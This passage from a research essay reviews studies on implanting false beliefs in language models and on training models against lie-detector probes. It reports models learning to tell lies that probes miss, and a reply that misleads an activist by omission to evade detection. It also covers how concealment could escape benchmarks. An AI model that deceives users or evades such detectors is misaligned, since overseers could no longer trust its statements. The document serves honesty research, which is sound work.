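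For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model 20 false and 20 true facts, then added 20 facts they had not taught it. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the last. If the probe failed on an implanted falsehood, they had not found a direction that both separated that falsehood from real knowledge and worked on the other topics.

The probe's successes are harder to interpret, because a model can represent two claims differently and still believe both. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one feature the probe relied on seemed to track how "normal" a text is.

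A successfully implanted belief is closer to the "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues described than to concealment. The prompted models are more worrying for lie detection. The ordinary truth probe classified most of the prompted claims as true, yet the models could still recover the real facts when challenged. A probe's classification can therefore reverse while the model keeps its knowledge, although the probe may have correctly detected what the model was treating as true at the time.

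### How closely is one truth tied to others?

The inverse cube law is an example of a brittle belief. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems, and the belief even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model identified the law as false.

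One explanation is that the law conflicts with too many other things the model knows. Under the real inverse square law, the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows as the 1.5th power of its distance. Under an inverse cube law, it would grow as the square. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the two laws give it a year of

1.52^1.5 ≈ 1.9 Earth years or 1.52² ≈ 2.3 Earth years

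The first figure is correct. A model that fully incorporated the inverse cube law of gravity would have to change its stored figure for the length of Mars's year or for Mars's distance from the Sun, then do the same for every other planet. Otherwise, it would have to keep the law separate from the rest of its astronomy. Changing a fact about Dustin Johnson's career would affect far fewer other facts.

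However, the obvious falsehoods may have failed because the training data repeat the truth so often. The probability that the original model gave each false claim explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. People also tend to write a lot about facts with many consequences, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare a famous fact that little depends on, such as a film star's birthday, with an obscure one that many calculations use.

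If connections between facts protect a truth representation, the protection is weakest for isolated facts. Many of the lies developers most want to catch are about isolated facts, such as whether a model deleted a file or whether a part is in stock. Changing how a model represents such a fact would create few contradictions elsewhere.

Extra reasoning didn't expose the contradictions either. Slocum and colleagues taught six false claims to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its belief in the claims hardly changed, and it reversed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. Models can evidently reason with a false belief without detecting the contradictions, at least when training hasn't rewarded them for looking.

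### Did the models get worse at anything else?

Training on synthetic documents can damage a model's general ability to tell what is real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They trained models on documents about AI systems with unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves, and then asked the models whether people, companies and objects were real. Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before the training and a 53% chance after it.

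They compared this with a method called grafting, in which they trained a copy of the model from before post-training and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The ability score below averages tests of knowledge, science, following instructions and using tools. The last two columns show how much more likely the model, or a truth probe reading its activations, was to treat real entities as real than made-up ones:

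| Model | Ability score | Gap in the model's answers (points) | Gap in the probe's output (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 80.7 | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, usual training | 75.1 | 31.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 77.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 78.6 | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, usual training | 72.7 | 22.6 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 72.8 | 66.1 | 20.7 |

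The Qwen results fit the load-bearing argument, because the version that lost more of its truth signal also lost more ability. But both versions of Llama lost about six points of ability, even though the usual training reduced the probe's gap more than twice as much as grafting did.

A second stage of training, which taught the models not to reveal their unusual behaviours, makes the link look weaker still. In the conventionally trained Qwen models, the ability score fell by roughly another three points even though the old truth signal became easier to read, with the AUROC of truth probes fitted to the original model rising from 0.65 to 0.75.

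Most of the loss seems to come from how researchers train the model, not from the false belief. When Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false claims, grafting avoided 94% of the ability loss that the usual training caused. The resulting beliefs were only slightly weaker, scoring 82 compared with 93 for the usual training. In the experiments on unusual behaviours, starting each document with a special tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the reality drift. On average, the conventionally trained Qwen gave made-up entities a 27.7% probability of being real with the tag, down from 58.8% without it.

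Standard exams can miss this kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, taught copies of Qwen3-8B a single false fact each. The copies lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones, but their scores on MMLU, a graduate-level science test and a set of school mathematics problems changed by no more than noise.

### Training with a lie detector

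Training a model on false beliefs shows what happens when its representation of a truth changes, but lie detection is about models that still represent the truth and say something else. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether training with a lie detector makes models honest or just better at avoiding detection. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with an awkward fact in the system prompt, a user question about it, and two prepared replies, one truthful and one deceptive.

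Their set-up imitates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, and expensive ones prefer the truth. A linear probe decides which replies the expensive reviewers check, which leads to these rewards:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
| Truthful reply | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

If the probe catches a share *p* of lies, a typical lie earns an average of

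2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

On average, a lie earns more than the truth only when *p*, the chance that the probe catches it, is below one third. Yet under reinforcement learning, models lied in more than 85% of their replies even when the probe caught as many as about 70% of the lies in the dataset. If the probe had caught the models' own lies at that 70% rate, a lie would have earned −0.1 on average. The models must therefore have learned to produce the kinds of lie that the probe misses.

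Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** When the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, reinforcement learning mostly produced honest models.
- **A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model.** With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero. A weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies.
- **Less exploration.** Models that learned only from the prepared replies, without trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

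Cundy and Gleave's experiment doesn't show whether changing a truth representation reduces ability, because the probe never read the trained model's activations. They ran each reply through the original model and applied the probe there, so the trained model could evade the probe only by changing its words. FAR.AI's coding experiments exposed the same weakness in the fourth premise.

They also did not measure ability, and they acknowledge that the dataset has no measure of whether a reply accomplishes a task. With the weakest penalty, every reply followed the same stilted template, but a model can fall into a template for many reasons unrelated to truth.

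*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. One of its conversations shows how a change of wording can help a misleading reply escape detection by the probe. An activist asks an AI assistant how the preparations are going, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One trained model told her that they were "in a strong position", and the probe gave this reply a suspicion score of 1.0000. Another warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters but didn't mention the leak, and its reply scored 0.0009. The second reply misleads her by omission, so it contains much less for a probe for false statements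 to detect.

Larger models told fewer undetected lies when the probe was accurate. With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The Qwen models showed a noisier decline with size when the probe caught at least 90% of lies, and no clear trend when it caught 70% or fewer.

The larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point helped keep them that way. The result therefore does not show that larger models depend more on their truth representations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied the probe to the original model's activations, although they report that a probe retrained on the trained models' activations gave about the same results. They did not study the effect on other abilities.

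The results also depend on the probe's training data. In the Qwen models, a probe trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest replies when it caught 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes trained on a different honesty dataset wrongly flagged 43% to 67%.

### Why ordinary benchmarks can miss the cost

Other researchers have trained models to evade detectors that read activations. In one study, concealment left simple behaviour intact but reduced accuracy on a complex task. In another, benchmark scores barely changed. The first result fits the argument that hiding truth representations degrades reasoning, although any tight restriction on a model's activations might make a hard task harder, whether or not it affects truth representations. The second appears to be evidence against the argument, but benchmark scores would not reflect a loss that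 occurs only in other situations.

A model may conceal the truth only in certain contexts, such as when a customer asks about stock. If nothing in an exam resembles that situation, the model takes the exam with its truth representations unchanged. Even if a few questions do trigger concealment, the average hides most of the effect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and concealment lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points on the 20 questions that trigger it. It gets six more questions wrong, so its score falls by 0.6 points. The standard error of the score is

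√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, so the loss would be invisible.

Training can restrict a change to one context. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts. They put a tag containing the fact before each document, so that the model would learn to believe any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions about new facts, the share of replies that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86% as the number of training facts grew to 10,000. They chose a learning rate at which the model did not believe a false fact without the tag, and this model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones. A false belief that a prompt can switch on and off is close to the temporary delusion that Evans and colleagues imagined.

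It is less certain how deep these beliefs go. They gave way under pressure more easily than those implanted by training on one fact at a time. In a larger 27-billion-parameter model, at most 20% of replies used the fact without citing the prompt. Inside the smaller model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent than when it recalled real facts. But Sutradhar and Roger looked for those words with a method fitted to the original model, which could miss a judgment that the trained model encoded differently.

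Benchmarks may also test the wrong abilities. A multiple-choice exam mostly tests recall, while the hidden fact may matter only for planning or for checking a claim. Results can differ even between exams, as they did when Li and colleagues switched off truth neurons.

### Measuring ability during concealment

A fair test has to measure a model's ability on tasks that require the truth while the model is hiding it. The warehouse model could tell a customer that a part is in stock and, in the same conversation, privately decide whether to reorder it. The records should show an empty shelf in half of the conversations, so that a model that always reorders is right only half of the time. Each conversation would also include a task that doesn't depend on the stock, such as converting a price into euros.

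Comparing the model with its original version isn't enough, because any fine-tuning can do damage, as reality drift shows. The better comparison is with a control model that has had the same amount of training and tells the same lies, but whose training never penalised it for detection. Let *K* be the control model's accuracy and *H* that of the model trained to evade the detector. The cost of concealment is then

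*C* = (*K*(needs the truth) − *H*(needs the truth)) − (*K*(other) − *H*(other))

With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Model | Reordering accuracy while lying (%) | Currency accuracy while lying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 90 | 95 |
| Trained to evade the detector | 72 | 93 |

The evading model does 18 points worse at reordering and 2 points worse at currency conversion, so *C*, the difference, is 16 points. The load-bearing argument predicts a positive *C*. If *C* is close to zero and the detector now misses the lies, the model can still use truth information that the detector no longer picks up.

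The test needs many conversations. If each of the four accuracies is 80%, measured on 400 conversations, each has a standard error of about 2 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of *C* is about 4 points, so the test could easily miss a true *C* of 5 points.

Researchers would also have to include every conversation in which the model made the false claim, not just those that the detector missed. The model may sometimes misread the records and conclude that the part is in stock. The detector shouldn't flag these mistakes, because they aren't lies, but the model will still fail to reorder the part. Counting only the claims that the detector missed would overrepresent these mistakes and make concealment seem to impair the model more than it does.

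The result will also depend on whether the evasion training rewards correct reordering. If it does, training encourages the model to keep the information another way, and *C* measures the drop in performance that remains. Without that reward, *C* may also include a drop that the model could have avoided. Running both versions would show how much of the drop is avoidable.

If the model lost little ability, it might have kept a hidden second record of the truth, or it might just have reread the stock record after answering the customer. The difference doesn't matter to the argument that hiding truth representations must degrade reasoning, because rereading the record would also let the model keep using a truth that the detector can't pick up, with little loss of ability.

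Cooney and colleagues' models could supply part of such a test. They deny knowing the user's gender but use it when they translate into French, so translation requires the hidden belief. Researchers could train these models to evade a probe and check whether they still choose the correct gendered endings after denying that they know the user's gender. Gender affects only a few words in a translation, though, so the test should also include hidden facts on which longer chains of reasoning depend.
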